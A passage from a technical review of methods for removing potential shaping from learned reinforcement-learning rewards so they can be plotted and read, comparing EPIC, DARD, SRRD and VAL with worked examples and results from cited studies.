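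Jenner and Gleave then trained two reward models on synthetic preferences between trajectory fragments. For the first, they generated preferences from the true reward using the standard model of noisy choice. For the second, they learned the optimal value function of mountain car and used it to shape the true reward before generating preferences. This shaping imitates people who give credit for progress toward a goal.

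Both learned rewards were noisy before and after preprocessing, but the preprocessed curves were much simpler, especially for the model trained on value-shaped preferences. Sparsity worked better than smoothness here, and using |r| or the logarithm in the cost function made almost no difference. This is the most encouraging result for practical use because it concerns a learned reward with a realistic source of shaping.

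### Is the leftover noise real?

Jenner and Gleave think the leftover noise probably reflects real errors in the learned rewards rather than a flaw in their method. If a learned reward were the true reward plus shaping, the true reward would be among the candidates, and a successful search would find it or something at least as simple. The search did find simple rewards when the only complication was known shaping.

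This argument depends on how well the search works, and it is strong for the grids. The search handled every potential tested, including random ones. The experiments on learned rewards were also repeated with the |r| costs, which are convex when every state has its own potential, so a poor local minimum can't explain the noise in those heatmaps. Gradient descent could still have stopped early, but solving the linear program would rule that out.

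The argument is weaker for mountain car. The search removed linear potentials completely but the complex one only partly. Mountain car's optimal value function is far from linear, so the model trained on value-shaped preferences resembles the complex case. Some of what remains in its curve could be shaping that the potential network failed to remove.

Comparing routes would test whether the noise comes from potential shaping, without any search. In the Goal grid, an agent far from the goal can go right and then up, or up and then right. Both routes end on the same square and have a true reward of 0. If a learned reward gives them discounted totals of 0.3 and −0.1, every equivalent reward has the same gap of 0.4, so no potential can produce a clean heatmap. The gap is a real deviation from the true reward. The test is harder to apply to mountain car, where different series of actions rarely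 end at exactly the same position and speed.

A real deviation can still have no effect on behavior. In an environment with random outcomes, some of the noise could be the S′-redistribution that Skalse and colleagues describe, which is harmless while the dynamics stay fixed. If every move in a grid has only one outcome, there is nothing to redistribute, so S′-redistribution can't explain the noise in the grid heatmaps. That noise could still be too small to change which action is best.

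McKinney, Krueger and colleagues studied when such errors matter in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023). They learned a reward from synthetic preferences, froze it, and trained a new agent on it from scratch. One environment had two rooms joined by a narrow doorway, and the agent earned reward for staying in the inside room. The agent that collected the training data usually stayed inside, so the data hardly constrained the reward outside. The learned networks sometimes gave high rewards to places in the outside room for no good reason.

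The original agent did well anyway. Some of the new agents did substantially better than the original, and almost as many did substantially worse, with returns near zero. When McKinney and colleagues averaged five separately trained reward networks, the false peaks shrank and every new agent did at least as well as the original.

Their experiment partly supports Jenner and Gleave's reading, because it shows that noise in a reward learned from preferences can be a real error with serious consequences. Those consequences varied from run to run, so a noisy heatmap is a reason to retrain an agent and check, but is not enough to show that the noise will do serious harm. Averaging several networks differs from preprocessing as a remedy because it changes the reward that trains the agent, not just the plot of it.

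A plot would be more helpful if it marked the values that the data do not determine. *MAVRL* (2026), which infers rewards from several types of feedback, does this with heatmaps of 10 × 10 grids. The color of each square shows the average inferred reward, and the square shrinks as the variance grows. The rewards come from as few as 2 demonstrations, 256 comparisons or 128 ratings. The only preprocessing described for these plots is a linear normalization of the values. If the candidate rewards can also differ by shaping, some of the variance will reflect differences that don't affect behavior, so one would have to preprocess each candidate before measuring the variance.

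### No one has tested the readers

Jenner and Gleave judge readability by looking at their own figures, without scoring it or testing readers. They could have reported how far J fell, but the three-state example shows that a lower J can come with a less obvious picture. The heatmaps for rewards with known shaping are convincing without a formal test because the recovered pattern plainly matches the original. Whether the learned rewards became "significantly simpler" is a matter of opinion, and even if they did, people might not catch more errors in them.

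A user study in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) suggests how such a test could work. Participants chose which reward functions would lead to better policies. When they saw only the reward functions, they were right 65% of the time on average, and 55% of them did no better than random guessing. Several said the functions were hard to interpret and slow to compare. When participants also saw a numerical score of each reward's alignment, the average rose to 93%. The study did not examine preprocessing, but it shows that people can struggle badly to judge rewards even when they can inspect them. It would be easy to add a condition in which participants see preprocessed plots.

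Another option is to replace the readers with a model. Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2024), in *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*, explain a reward by showing two short trajectories that start in the same state, together with the average reward of each. To measure how informative these pairs are, they trained a neural network on 800 of them and had it predict the rewards of new trajectories from 46 hand-chosen features. The correlation between its predictions and the actual rewards was at most 0.60. They had learned the reward with AIRL in a small grid, and they note that this reward often gave different values to situations that looked alike, much like the grid rewards above. They acknowledge that their results don't show whether the explanations would help a person.

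Shaping can also distort these explanations. The two trajectories start in the same state but may end in different ones, so the difference between their rewards depends partly on the potentials of the final states. Jenner and Gleave regard preprocessing as a first step that people can combine with other ways of explaining a reward, and it would be natural to use it here.

### Does a readable reward perform worse?

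Wehner and colleagues group Jenner and Gleave's method with attempts to imitate a reward network using a decision tree, and warn that such interpretable representations can reduce performance. They prefer methods that explain a reward after training without changing it.

The concern is reasonable for decision trees, because a small tree may be unable to represent a complicated reward. It does not apply to preprocessing as Jenner and Gleave use it, because their search produces a second reward for the plot and leaves the learned one unchanged, so an agent can still train on the learned reward. In that sense, preprocessing is one of the after-training methods that Wehner and colleagues prefer.

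The objection would matter if someone trained an agent on the cleaned reward. Equivalent rewards have the same best policy, but an agent may find that policy much faster with one than with another. Jenner and Gleave acknowledge this limitation. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, measured the difference. They trained agents on 9 × 9 grids, let them see only a small area around them, and changed only the reward between runs.

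In one task, the agent had to cross a line of lava through a single gap. Shaping based on the shortest walkable path to the goal made learning faster than with the unshaped reward. Shaping based on straight-line distance had no detectable effect on learning speed, but it more than doubled the number of deaths in lava early in training. This can happen because potentials must be zero at the end of an episode, and here they were negative elsewhere. Halfway to the goal, a step into the lava therefore earned a bonus of about 0.5, while the best step forward earned about 0.12. Dying is penalized only through the loss of later rewards, which the agent has not yet learned to expect early in training.

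In another task, which had a wall instead of lava, some agents with shortest-path shaping and a very small field of view got stuck in loops and never learned. Khabibullaev and Dandekar could not fully explain these failures.

Removing shaping from a training reward could therefore slow an agent's learning or help it, depending on the potential. A sparse reward is easy to read partly because it is zero almost everywhere, but this also means it gives little guidance to an agent that has just started learning. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) limits the reward to a small set of important states, and chooses those states and their rewards to be as informative as possible for the agent. Someone who only wants to inspect an existing reward can avoid this trade-off by keeping one version for training and another for reading.

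### What became of the method

Jenner and Gleave presented their work at a 2021 workshop on cooperative AI and published the code. Later researchers cite the method, but published uses of it on new reward models are hard to find. In their survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025) divide ways of evaluating a reward model into three groups: the performance of policies trained on it, its distance from a known reward, and interpretable representations. Preprocessing is their leading example of the last group. They recommend combining the groups because none is sufficient alone.

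Yu and colleagues reason that features of the shaped reward may also apply to the original, because shaping preserves the optimal policy. This is true of how a reward ranks policies, but not of most features visible on a plot, such as the sign of a reward or the number of zeros, because the search changes them.

In the most closely related later work, *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025) apply the same idea at an earlier stage, starting from an expert's policy instead of a finished reward. They describe all the rewards that explain the policy and search for the one that minimizes a chosen measure. These rewards can change over time, as when an agent explores, gets thirsty and then heads for water. One measure counts how often the reward changes, and they give an algorithm that minimizes it exactly in a reasonable time. Another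 favors rewards that combine only a few underlying features. In a 5 × 5 grid, using this second measure recovered the two true features, a home square and a water square, more cleanly than an earlier method. The recovered rewards also led to nearly optimal behavior after the researchers added barriers or sticky squares.

Shehab and colleagues treat noise differently from Jenner and Gleave. They point out that even small errors in the estimated policy can destroy the simple structure of the true reward, so they also accept rewards that fit the policy only approximately. Their method needs a lot of data and may oversimplify the reward. In a test where the true reward changed five times, the algorithm found all five changes with 8 million trajectories, an average of 3.5 with 1 million, and an average of 1.1 with 200,000. It never found more than five. Accepting approximate fits produces clean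 plots that can omit real structure, while requiring exact equivalence keeps all the real features of the learned reward and all its noise.

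## Errors from missing and impossible transitions

EPIC's formula removes all shaping if it has the reward for a transition from every state to every other, but real tasks rarely allow all those transitions. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) points out that a 10 × 10 grid has 10,000 ordered pairs of squares, but an agent that moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400 of the moves between them. A program can leave the impossible transitions out of its averages or use the reward network's outputs for them, but either choice can leave shaping in the plot.

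### Averages over a partial sample

Suppose the agent in the three-state example can no longer move directly between A and G in either direction. Seven moves remain, and EPIC's averages now cover only those seven.

EPIC should give the move from A to B the same value under the plain and shaped rewards, but it does not. Under the plain reward, moves out of A average 0, moves out of B average 1/3, and all seven moves average 2/7, so the value is 0 + 0.9 × 1/3 − 0 − 0.9 × 2/7 = 0.04. Under the shaped reward, the three averages are 2.25, −0.17 and −0.21, so the value is 4.5 − 0.15 − 2.25 + 0.19 = 2.29.

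| Move | EPIC, plain reward | EPIC, shaped reward | VAL, either reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to A | −0.26 | −0.03 | −0.24 |
| A to B | 0.04 | 2.29 | 0.24 |
| B to A | −0.59 | −2.62 | −0.76 |
| B to B | −0.29 | −0.29 | −0.29 |
| B to G | 0.86 | 2.88 | 1.05 |
| G to B | −0.46 | −2.71 | −0.67 |
| G to G | 0.69 | 0.47 | 0.67 |

Nyanhongo and colleagues call the leftover difference residual shaping. To see where it comes from, let N(s) be the average potential of the states that the sampled moves from s lead to. Shaping adds γN(s) − Φ(s) to the average reward out of s. The −Φ(s) part does its job and cancels the shaping in the raw reward, but the γN(s) part remains. The output for a move from s to s′ is then off by

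γ²N(s′) − γN(s) + a constant.

If every transition were possible, N would be the same for all states and the expression would equal zero. Here N is 2.5 for A, 5 for B and 7.5 for G, so the error for A to B is 0.81 × 5 − 0.9 × 2.5 + 0.45 = 2.25.

The error is itself potential shaping, with γN as the potential. In a task that never ends, EPIC's output therefore ranks policies correctly however poor the sample, but a plot of it still shows some shaping. Because N(s) is an average over neighboring states, a potential that varies randomly from state to state mostly averages out, while one that rises steadily toward a goal remains almost intact. Unfortunately, people teach the second kind when they reward progress.

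VAL gives both rewards the same values because it uses only moves that occur. (The table uses the policy that picks evenly among the remaining moves.)

The main version that Nyanhongo and colleagues tested makes the error worse. It divides each sum by the number of transitions a complete sample would contain, which amounts to counting every missing reward as zero. In the example, this gives 0.10 for the plain reward and 3.00 for the shaped one. They found that dividing by the number of transitions present generally works better when the sample is sparse.

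They also measured the effect in an environment with eight states and one action. The underlying reward was 1 for every transition, the potentials were random numbers with magnitudes up to 20, and γ was 0.5. EPIC's output for one chosen transition should have been 0 regardless of the potentials. Over 1,000 random draws, its standard deviation was 0 with no transitions missing, 2.84 with about 33% missing, and 7.36 with about 77% missing. If the potentials were spread evenly over their range, the raw shaped reward would have a standard deviation of about 12.9, so with about 77% missing, EPIC removed less than half of that variation.

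### Rewards for jumps that cannot happen

If the averages include impossible transitions, no transitions are missing, but the network's values for the impossible ones can be arbitrary. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) showed that such values can ruin EPIC's output, and proposed a formula that mostly avoids using them.

Their method, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), uses a model of the environment to predict next states:

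C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)]

In DARD, S′ is a state that could follow s, and S″ is a state that could follow s′, whereas EPIC draws both from the whole environment. All the potentials cancel in both methods, and the proof for DARD holds for any transition model, even a wrong one.

Wulfe and colleagues tested it in two simulated environments: Bouncing Balls, where an agent has to reach a goal while other balls bounce around it, and Reacher, where a robot arm has to touch a target. They used the Pearson distance, √((1 − ρ)/2), to measure how far each reward was from the true one, where ρ is the correlation between the two cleaned rewards. The distance is 0 for a perfect positive correlation, about 0.71 for no correlation, and 1 for a perfect negative correlation. The table shows distances on transitions from random actions and, for Reacher,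 the true return of policies trained on each reward.

| Reward | EPIC, Balls | DARD, Balls | EPIC, Reacher | DARD, Reacher | Return, Reacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaped, with noise on impossible transitions | 0.642 | 0 | 0.529 | 0 | 83.4 |
| Network fitted to the shaped reward | 0.690 | 0.028 | 0.182 | 0.050 | 82.3 |
| Same, trained on shuffled transitions | 0.014 | 0.012 | 0.027 | 0.031 | 80.4 |
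| Network fitted to preferences | 0.697 | 0.110 | 0.165 | 0.064 | 32.8 |

The networks in the second and third rows learned the same shaped reward, but the third row's network also trained on randomly paired states, the kind of impossible transition that EPIC uses. That extra training alone cut EPIC's distance in Bouncing Balls from 0.690 to 0.014. Without it, EPIC did slightly worse than no cleaning, which gave 0.642. In Reacher, DARD ranked the preference-trained and fitted rewards correctly, but EPIC put the preference-trained one closer to the true reward, even though policies trained on it earned less than half as much.

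When neighboring transitions all earn nearly the same reward, as in robot tasks with very short time steps, DARD's subtraction of local averages removes most of the signal and leaves the network's noise. On a maze task of this kind, a well-fitted reward had a DARD distance of 0.195 and an EPIC distance of 0.015. Lengthening the time step fivefold reduced the DARD distance to 0.016. A plot made with VAL probably has the same problem, because VAL also compares actions taken from the same state.

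### What DARD leaves in and what it changes

DARD's last term still needs rewards for unlikely transitions. It pairs a state that could follow s with a state that could follow s′, and the agent may not be able to get from the first to the second. In the seven-move example, removing the shaping from the reward for moving from A to B requires the reward for moving from A to G. If the network gives the correct shaped value of 10 for A to G, DARD outputs 0, the same as for the plain reward, but if the network gives 0, DARD outputs 1.5.

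Skalse and colleagues criticize DARD in *STARC* because it can assign a positive distance to two rewards that are zero on every possible transition but differ on impossible ones. Their example is an environment where three states follow each other in a fixed cycle.

Skalse and colleagues also point out that DARD's output may not be equivalent to the input reward, which matters more for plots than their other criticism. A shaping term splits into a part that depends on s and a part that depends on s′, but DARD's last term depends on both together. They say it is unclear whether the output even ranks policies the same way as the input.

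In the seven-move example, DARD changes how the reward ranks behaviours. Applied to the plain reward, it gives 0 for both moves out of A. Out of B it gives −1/3 for going to A or staying and 2/3 for going to G, and out of G it gives −1/2 for leaving and 1/2 for staying. Under the plain reward, waiting in A and shuttling between A and B both return 0 if continued forever. Under DARD's version, waiting still returns 0 but shuttling returns −1.58. A reader of the plot would conclude that the designer wanted the agent to stay out of B.

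This makes DARD a poor choice for a picture meant to show the original reward in another form. DARD still works as a distance, because it maps equivalent rewards to the same output, which is what a comparison needs.

### SRRD: a second round of averages

The Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD) of Nyanhongo and colleagues starts from EPIC's formula with averages over observed transitions, then adds four terms to cancel the residual shaping:

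C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S₁) − R(s, A, S₂) − γR(S₃, A, S₄) + γ²R(S₁, A, S₅) − γR(S₂, A, S₆) + γR(S₃, A, S₆) − γ²R(S₄, A, S₅)]

S₁ contains the states that follow s′, and S₂ the non-terminal states that follow s. S₃ contains all the starting states in the sample, and S₄ the states that follow them. S₅ contains the states that follow those in S₁, and S₆ the states that follow those in S₂.

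After the first four terms, the potentials of S₁ to S₄ remain. Each new term begins in one of these groups, so its shaping contains that group's potential with the opposite sign and cancels it. The new terms also add the potentials of S₅ and S₆, but these cancel because each appears twice with opposite signs.

The cancellation is exact only if the sample contains every transition the formula uses. The last two terms use transitions from anywhere in the sample to S₅ or S₆, and many of those will be missing. With the two transitions removed from the three-state example, SRRD gives 0.12 for A to B under the plain reward and 1.38 under the shaped one, a gap of 1.26, compared with 2.25 for EPIC.

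Nyanhongo and colleagues prove upper limits on the residual shaping relative to the size of the reward. If M is the largest potential and Z the largest reward, the limits are M/Z for EPIC, 2M/3Z for DARD and M/3Z for SRRD. The threefold difference between EPIC and SRRD comes from the denominators. The proof uses the same limit of 2M on the residual shaping for all three methods, then divides it by a bound on the cleaned reward that grows with the number of terms in the formula. The intermediate steps are more informative because they limit the residual separately for each method. It is at most (1 + γ)M for EPIC, γ(1 + γ)M for DARD and γ²(1 + γ)M for SRRD. With γ = 0.7, the value in the paper's main experiments, these limits are 1.7M, 1.19M and 0.83M. With γ = 0.99 they are almost the same.

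A simpler way to go further is to apply EPIC's correction to its own output, again with averages over the moves present. This shrinks the gap for A to B from 2.25 to 1.01 and then to 0.46. With more rounds, the values approach the VAL column of the table. Nyanhongo and colleagues describe a similar extension of SRRD with more and more terms, but stop at two rounds because each round requires more computation. They avoid VAL for the same reason. That choice makes sense for comparing thousands of rewards, but a person who wants to read one reward usually has enough compute to estimate one value function.

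### How SRRD performed

The main experiments used a 20 × 20 grid and a 20 × 20 version of Bouncing Balls. In each trial, Nyanhongo and colleagues created a reward and a shaped copy, sampled both with between 1 and 2,000 runs of a random policy, and cleaned the samples. The correct distance between the two rewards was 0. When the agent sometimes jumped to a random state, SRRD's distance fell toward 0 at lower coverage than DARD's or EPIC's, though DARD and EPIC improved as coverage grew. When the agent could move only to adjacent states, coverage stayed below 10% however many runs they collected. Under this restriction, SRRD was clearly the best, and EPIC was hardly better than no cleaning.

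For a test closer to real use, they had a program identify which of several agents a reward came from, by finding the most similar rewards with known labels. It covered seven domains, including the game StarCraft II, robot manipulation and hospital records, with one hand-written and three learned types of reward in each. Averaging their accuracy figures gives:

| Rewards | No cleaning | EPIC | DARD | SRRD |
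|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 63.9% | 65.4% | 66.1% | 70.9% |
| Learned from demonstrations | 68.4% | 71.3% | 71.3% | 74.5% |

SRRD was significantly better than EPIC in 22 of the 28 combinations and better than DARD in 24. Its lead over EPIC was smaller for learned rewards, which Nyanhongo and colleagues attribute to differences that are not potential shaping.

They tested that kind of difference directly by adding random noise to the grid rewards. With noise up to the size of the largest shaped reward, SRRD kept some of its lead. With noise up to five times as large, all three methods did about as badly as no cleaning. A cleaning method should behave this way, because such noise is a real difference between the rewards that no potential can produce.

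They also fitted a regression to the observed rewards and used it to predict the missing ones. This helped when the reward was a polynomial in the agent's coordinates and hurt when it was sinusoidal or random. A reward network fills in missing rewards in much the same way, so its values on unseen transitions are useful only if the pattern it learned also holds there.

A small result in the paper's appendix bears most directly on plots. Nyanhongo and colleagues trained a reward with AIRL on a 15 × 15 grid and compared two shaped samples of it. Even with every possible move included, the distance was about 0.58 with SRRD and between 0.63 and 0.70 with EPIC and DARD. A distance of 0.58 means a correlation of only 0.33, so two heatmaps of the same reward would look quite different even after both were cleaned with SRRD, the best of the three methods.

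Methods that solve for the potential avoid this failure. Fitting a least-squares potential to the seven remaining moves of the three-state example gives identical results for the plain and shaped rewards, because the fit can remove any added shaping. Missing moves affect only which representative the method returns, so two plots are comparable only if they use the same transitions and weights.

### The STARC experiments

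Skalse and colleagues compared the formulas in random environments with 32 states and 4 actions, which are small enough for exact calculations. For 49,152 pairs of rewards, they measured how well each distance correlated with regret, the return an agent loses by optimizing one reward when the other is correct. The correlation was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for VAL.

Missing samples can't explain this difference. VAL also removes S′-redistribution and ignores impossible transitions, while EPIC and DARD treat both as real differences between rewards. After cleaning, measuring size and distance by absolute values instead of squares raised VAL's correlation to 0.873, and one unsuitable pair of measures lowered EPIC's to 0.052.

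VAL was less accurate when Skalse and colleagues had to estimate it. In Reacher, which has continuous states, they compared the true reward with four others on a scale where 0 means equivalent and 2 means opposite. A copy of the true reward with random potential shaping should have scored 0, but the estimate was 0.90. They suggest this happened because the calculation adds up absolute values, so all noise counts as distance. That would explain the 0.90, but not why the negative of the true reward scored 1.71 instead of 2. Independent errors in the estimated value functions would explain both, because they make any two rewards look less related, whether the relation is positive or negative. The order of the four rewards was still correct.

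A distance of 0.90 on this scale corresponds to a correlation of about 0.60 between the cleaned reward and its cleaned copy, so plots of the two could look quite different.

### From distances to plots

All these experiments measured distances between rewards, which reduce a whole plot to one number. If two equivalent rewards have a distance near 0 after cleaning, their plots must look alike on the transitions tested, apart from scale and overall level. A large distance shows that the plots differ, but not where they differ.

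A plot can also be bad even when the distance between rewards is small. DARD gives equivalent rewards the same plot, but that plot can show a reward with different preferences from theirs. And a large error on a few rare transitions barely changes a correlation, though a reader might spot the error at once if the plot included those transitions.

Gleave and colleagues built a reward to exploit this last gap. In a maze, their Mirage reward matched the true one everywhere except near a false goal on the far side of a wall, where it gave a higher reward than the real goal. Its EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.017 on transitions from a random policy and practically zero on an expert's transitions. Yet policies trained on Mirage had a true return of −30.4, against −5.2 for policies trained on the true reward. The distance rose to 0.397 on transitions from a mix of random and expert actions,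 in which the agent often got round the wall and then strayed. A plot along the expert's path would also have missed the difference, because no cleaning formula can reveal a reward on transitions that aren't plotted.

The correlation with regret is even less direct evidence about readability. It shows that VAL better predicts how much harm a wrong reward will do, but none of these studies asked people to read a cleaned plot.

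### Checks before reading a plot

The most direct check is to choose a potential, add its shaping to the learned reward, clean the result and see whether the plot changes. Any change is residual shaping. The formulas for EPIC, DARD, SRRD and VAL are all linear, so cleaning the shaping term by itself should also give a blank plot. In the seven-move example, EPIC would instead show 2.25 for A to B.

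Whether this check is informative depends partly on the choice of potential. Independent random numbers for each state are the easiest case because they tend to average out, so the test should also include smooth potentials, such as the distance to the goal or the value function of a simple policy. In tasks that end, these potentials must be zero at the end of each episode.

The other is where to add the shaping. The test should add it only to transitions like those in the training data, because a real network learns shaping only for those. If the test also adds it to impossible transitions, EPIC can pass perfectly and still fail on a real network. Wulfe and colleagues tested both cases, and EPIC's distance was 0 for a reward with shaping everywhere and 0.642 for one with noise on impossible transitions. A related test replaces the network's outputs on all other transitions with random numbers.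 If the plot changes, it depends on values that the network never learned.

Repeating the calculation on separate halves of the data shows how much of the plot is sampling error. Wulfe and colleagues did something similar with 100 random subsets. EPIC's distances varied much more than DARD's for a network trained on ordinary transitions, but DARD's varied more for one trained on shuffled transitions.

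None of these checks would detect a formula that changes the preferences a reward encodes, as DARD can. Comparing two routes of equal length between the same states, before and after cleaning, can reveal such a change. In the seven-move example, going from B to G and back earns 1 more than staying in B for two steps under the plain reward. Both of EPIC's columns keep this gap, despite their residual shaping, but DARD's output reduces it to 0.85.

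A search for the best potential needs testing because gradient descent can stop too early. Gleave and colleagues tried a related search, for the equivalent version of one reward that is closest to another. In a simple task where an agent moves along a line, it gave a distance of 0.58 between two equivalent rewards, when the correct distance is zero. Restarting the search from several different potentials is an easy way to check for this problem.

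## What stays wrong or hidden after shaping is removed

### Errors that no potential can remove

A cleaning method that passes every check still leaves real errors in place, because a reward that favors the wrong outcome is not equivalent to the intended one. Suppose the learned reward in the three-state example wrongly adds 2 for staying in B. An agent could then stay in B forever for a return of 20, twice what it would get from going to G. Shaping cannot remove this advantage, but it can make it hard to see. With the earlier potentials (0 for A, 5 for B and 10 for G), staying in B scores 1.5, and three other moves score higher. After EPIC's cleaning with uniform distributions, staying in B scores 1.40, the highest value in the table, while staying in G scores 0.47.

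A reward that relies on the wrong cue is harder to catch, because it can match the intended reward on every transition in the plot. Michaud and colleagues' goal-block network closely matched the true reward on ordinary transitions from its training environment, so a heatmap of those transitions would have looked correct after shaping was removed. Michaud and colleagues exposed the flaw by using hand-made images.

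Michaud and colleagues found a similar problem in the Atari game Seaquest, where the network that predicted the reward depended most consistently on the score display. The display changes in the same step in which the player earns a point, so the network only had to detect a change in those pixels. In Breakout, the display updates one step later, and the network depended mostly on the ball. When they erased the score from the picture, the predicted reward stayed the same in Breakout but became much noisier in Seaquest.

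A plot can reveal a wrong cue only if it includes transitions where the cue or the goal appears without the other. Cleaning then helps readers judge whether the odd values could be shaping. Values that shaping can't explain may still be harmless. In the version of the grid with two goals, the goal-block network gave about 0 for reaching a goal and slightly negative values elsewhere. These are far from the true values of 1 for reaching a goal and 0 elsewhere, but reaching a goal still scored highest, which is probably why the trained policies did well.

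### Harmless differences that stay on the plot

Removing only shaping can also leave differences that don't matter. Jenner and Gleave point out that people rarely need a reward to work under all possible dynamics. If the dynamics are known, more changes to the reward are harmless, including S′-redistribution, and removing them could simplify the plot further.

In the three-state example, the best policy always goes to G and earns 1 per step. The reward for staying in B can have any value below 1 without changing that policy. One learned reward might give −3 for staying in B and another 0.8. A method that removes everything irrelevant to the best policy could set both values to 0, making the two plots identical. But if the way to G later closes, an agent with the 0.8 reward will settle in B, and an agent with the −3 reward will not.

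Jenner and Gleave suggest that removing a wider class of transformations than potential shaping might clear more of the noise from their grid heatmaps, but this would lose the guarantee that optimal policies are preserved under new dynamics. One could draw both versions. Anything that appears only in the version with just shaping removed is irrelevant in the current environment but could matter if the environment changes.

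### Equivalent rewards that train differently

A cleaned plot leaves out the potential, which can strongly affect training, as it did in the lava experiment. Readers may therefore be unable to predict from the plot what an imperfect learner does.

Two studies from 2026 measured how closely training results correlate with the distance between cleaned rewards. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compares systems in which a language model writes a reward function as code, trains a robot policy on it, and revises the code after seeing the results. Each simulated task comes with a hand-written reference reward, which the language model does not see. A benchmark score measures how well the trained policy does the task.

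The study computed the EPIC distance between the reference reward and the best reward from each of five rounds, for four systems. On ten robot-arm tasks, the average distance was about 0.2 for three systems and 0.3 for the fourth, compared with 0.65 for random rewards. A distance of 0.2 corresponds to a correlation of 0.92 between the two rewards after shaping is removed. On four tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo, distances ranged from 0.3 to 0.45, compared with 0.74 for random rewards.

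The distance hardly correlated with a policy's benchmark rank within its task. The rank correlation was −0.08 on the robot-arm tasks and +0.08 on the MuJoCo tasks, though it reached 0.4 in either direction on single tasks. Revision did not bring the rewards closer to the reference. Across 40 combinations of system and robot-arm task, the distance fell significantly in 1 and rose significantly in 10.

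Several features of the study could produce such weak correlations even if the cleaned reward matters a great deal:

- Most of the rewards were already close to the reference, so there was little variation left to explain the scores. EPIC distance was a much better predictor of regret in the STARC experiments, which used random rewards.
- The distances came from 1,024 transitions of a competent policy. An agent that has just started learning visits other states.
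- For these two groups of tasks, the researchers deliberately chose a modest training algorithm, because a stronger one solves several of the tasks under almost any reasonable reward. The scores therefore depend on how easy a reward is to learn from, which shaping can change.
- The reference reward is not the benchmark score, so a reward can differ from the reference and still produce a high score.

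The reference rewards can also be wrong. On walking and crawling tasks for a simulated humanoid, 9 of 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the reference reward, and the two human raters judged all 9 unnatural. Scripted policies that hopped backward or rocked in place earned about as much. In another task, a robot that scratched a patient's itch scored well on the reference reward but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with over 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. A cleaned plot that exactly matches a reference reward would have the same flaws.

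*MAVRL* reports both measures for three small grids, where it could calculate the distances exactly. It learned rewards from 11 combinations of demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and stop signals, and averaged each result over ten runs. Returns are scaled so that 0 is the return of a random policy and 100 is roughly the best possible.

On the grid with sparse rewards, two learned rewards that were almost equally far from the true reward led to clearly different returns. The combination of feedback types with the lowest distance, 0.380, had a return of only 82.3, while using all four types gave a distance of 0.383 and a return of 100. Another combination also had a return of 100, despite a larger distance of 0.442.

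Across the 11 combinations, the rank correlation between distance and return is −0.06 on this grid, −0.42 on a grid with a cliff and −0.67 on a grid with traps, so smaller distances went with higher returns on the last two. These figures are rough because each is based on only 11 averages, but they suggest that the near-zero result for the robot tasks does not hold in general.

A strong correlation of this kind would show that the distance is a useful predictor for a particular learner and set of tasks. The choice of transitions, the learner and errors in the reward all affect the correlation, so a weak one would not show that cleaning removed something important. To isolate the effect of shaping, researchers have to train the same learner on several exactly equivalent rewards. The lava experiment did this, so it is better evidence that a clean plot can omit something important for training.

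### What the removed potential records

People usually discard the potential after removing the shaping, but it contains information about which states count as progress under the learned reward. If people trained the reward by preferring clips in which a robot approaches a door, the potential should rise toward the door. If it also rises toward a window, they may have misjudged what counts as progress. In theory the rise toward the window would not change the best policy, but it could draw a new agent there early in training.

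Michaud and colleagues argue that an agent's objective may be simpler than its means of achieving it. Their example is a passenger who cannot predict a driver's turns but can predict that the car will reach the airport. A cleaned reward is meant to show only the objective, but the potential often describes part of how the agent achieves it, so it makes sense to plot the two side by side.

The potential also needs careful interpretation because it depends on the cleaning formula. The table lists the potentials that three formulas remove from the original and shaped rewards of the three-state example, in the order A, B, G.

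| Formula | From the original reward | From the shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| EPIC, uniform | −3.33, −3.33, −3.33 | −3.33, 1.67, 6.67 |
| Reference action: stay | 0, 0, −10 | 0, 5, 0 |
| Divergence-free, equal weights | −3.50, −3.50, −3.00 | −3.50, 1.50, 7.00 |

The shaping potential in this example rises from A through B to G. With "stay" as the reference action, the potential removed from the shaped reward peaks at B and is no higher at G than at A. The other two formulas show the rise.

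But subtracting the middle column's potential from the right column's gives 0, 5, 10 in every row. When two rewards have the same cleaned version, the difference between their removed potentials does not depend on the formula. Comparing the potentials removed from two such networks, for instance ones trained on judgments from different groups of people, is therefore more reliable than interpreting a single potential. If the cleaned versions differ, the comparison mixes shaping with real differences between the rewards.

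### The wrong discount factor

All the cleaning formulas need γ, but demonstrations do not determine it. The log-policy reward fits the demonstrations equally well for every γ, because γ multiplies a value function that is zero everywhere. *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (2025) credits Magnac and Thesmar with the general result that choices cannot separate the discount factor from current payoffs without restrictions on preferences.

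Suppose a learned reward contains shaping for γ = 0.9, but someone cleans it with γ = 0.99. The shaping term can be split up as

0.9Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [0.99Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] − 0.09Φ(s′).

The cleaning removes the part in brackets. What remains is a penalty of 0.09Φ(s′) for arriving in s′, which is largest in the states with the highest potential, often those near the goal. In the three-state example, EPIC then gives these scores, which depend only on the state the agent moves to:

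| Next state | Cleaned with 0.9 | Cleaned with 0.99 | Cleaned with 0.99, potentials doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.33 | 0.12 | 0.57 |
| B | −0.33 | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| G | 0.67 | 0.22 | −0.23 |

In the last column, A looks like the goal. An error of 0.09 in the discount factor is enough to reverse the plot if the potentials are large.

The right γ for cleaning is the one the agent will use in training. If that γ is 0.99, the penalty is real and belongs in the plot, because with the doubled potentials the agent would do best to stay in A.

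### Step costs and early endings

Designers often give the agent the same small penalty at every step to make it hurry. In a task that never ends, this penalty is pure shaping and does not affect the best policy.

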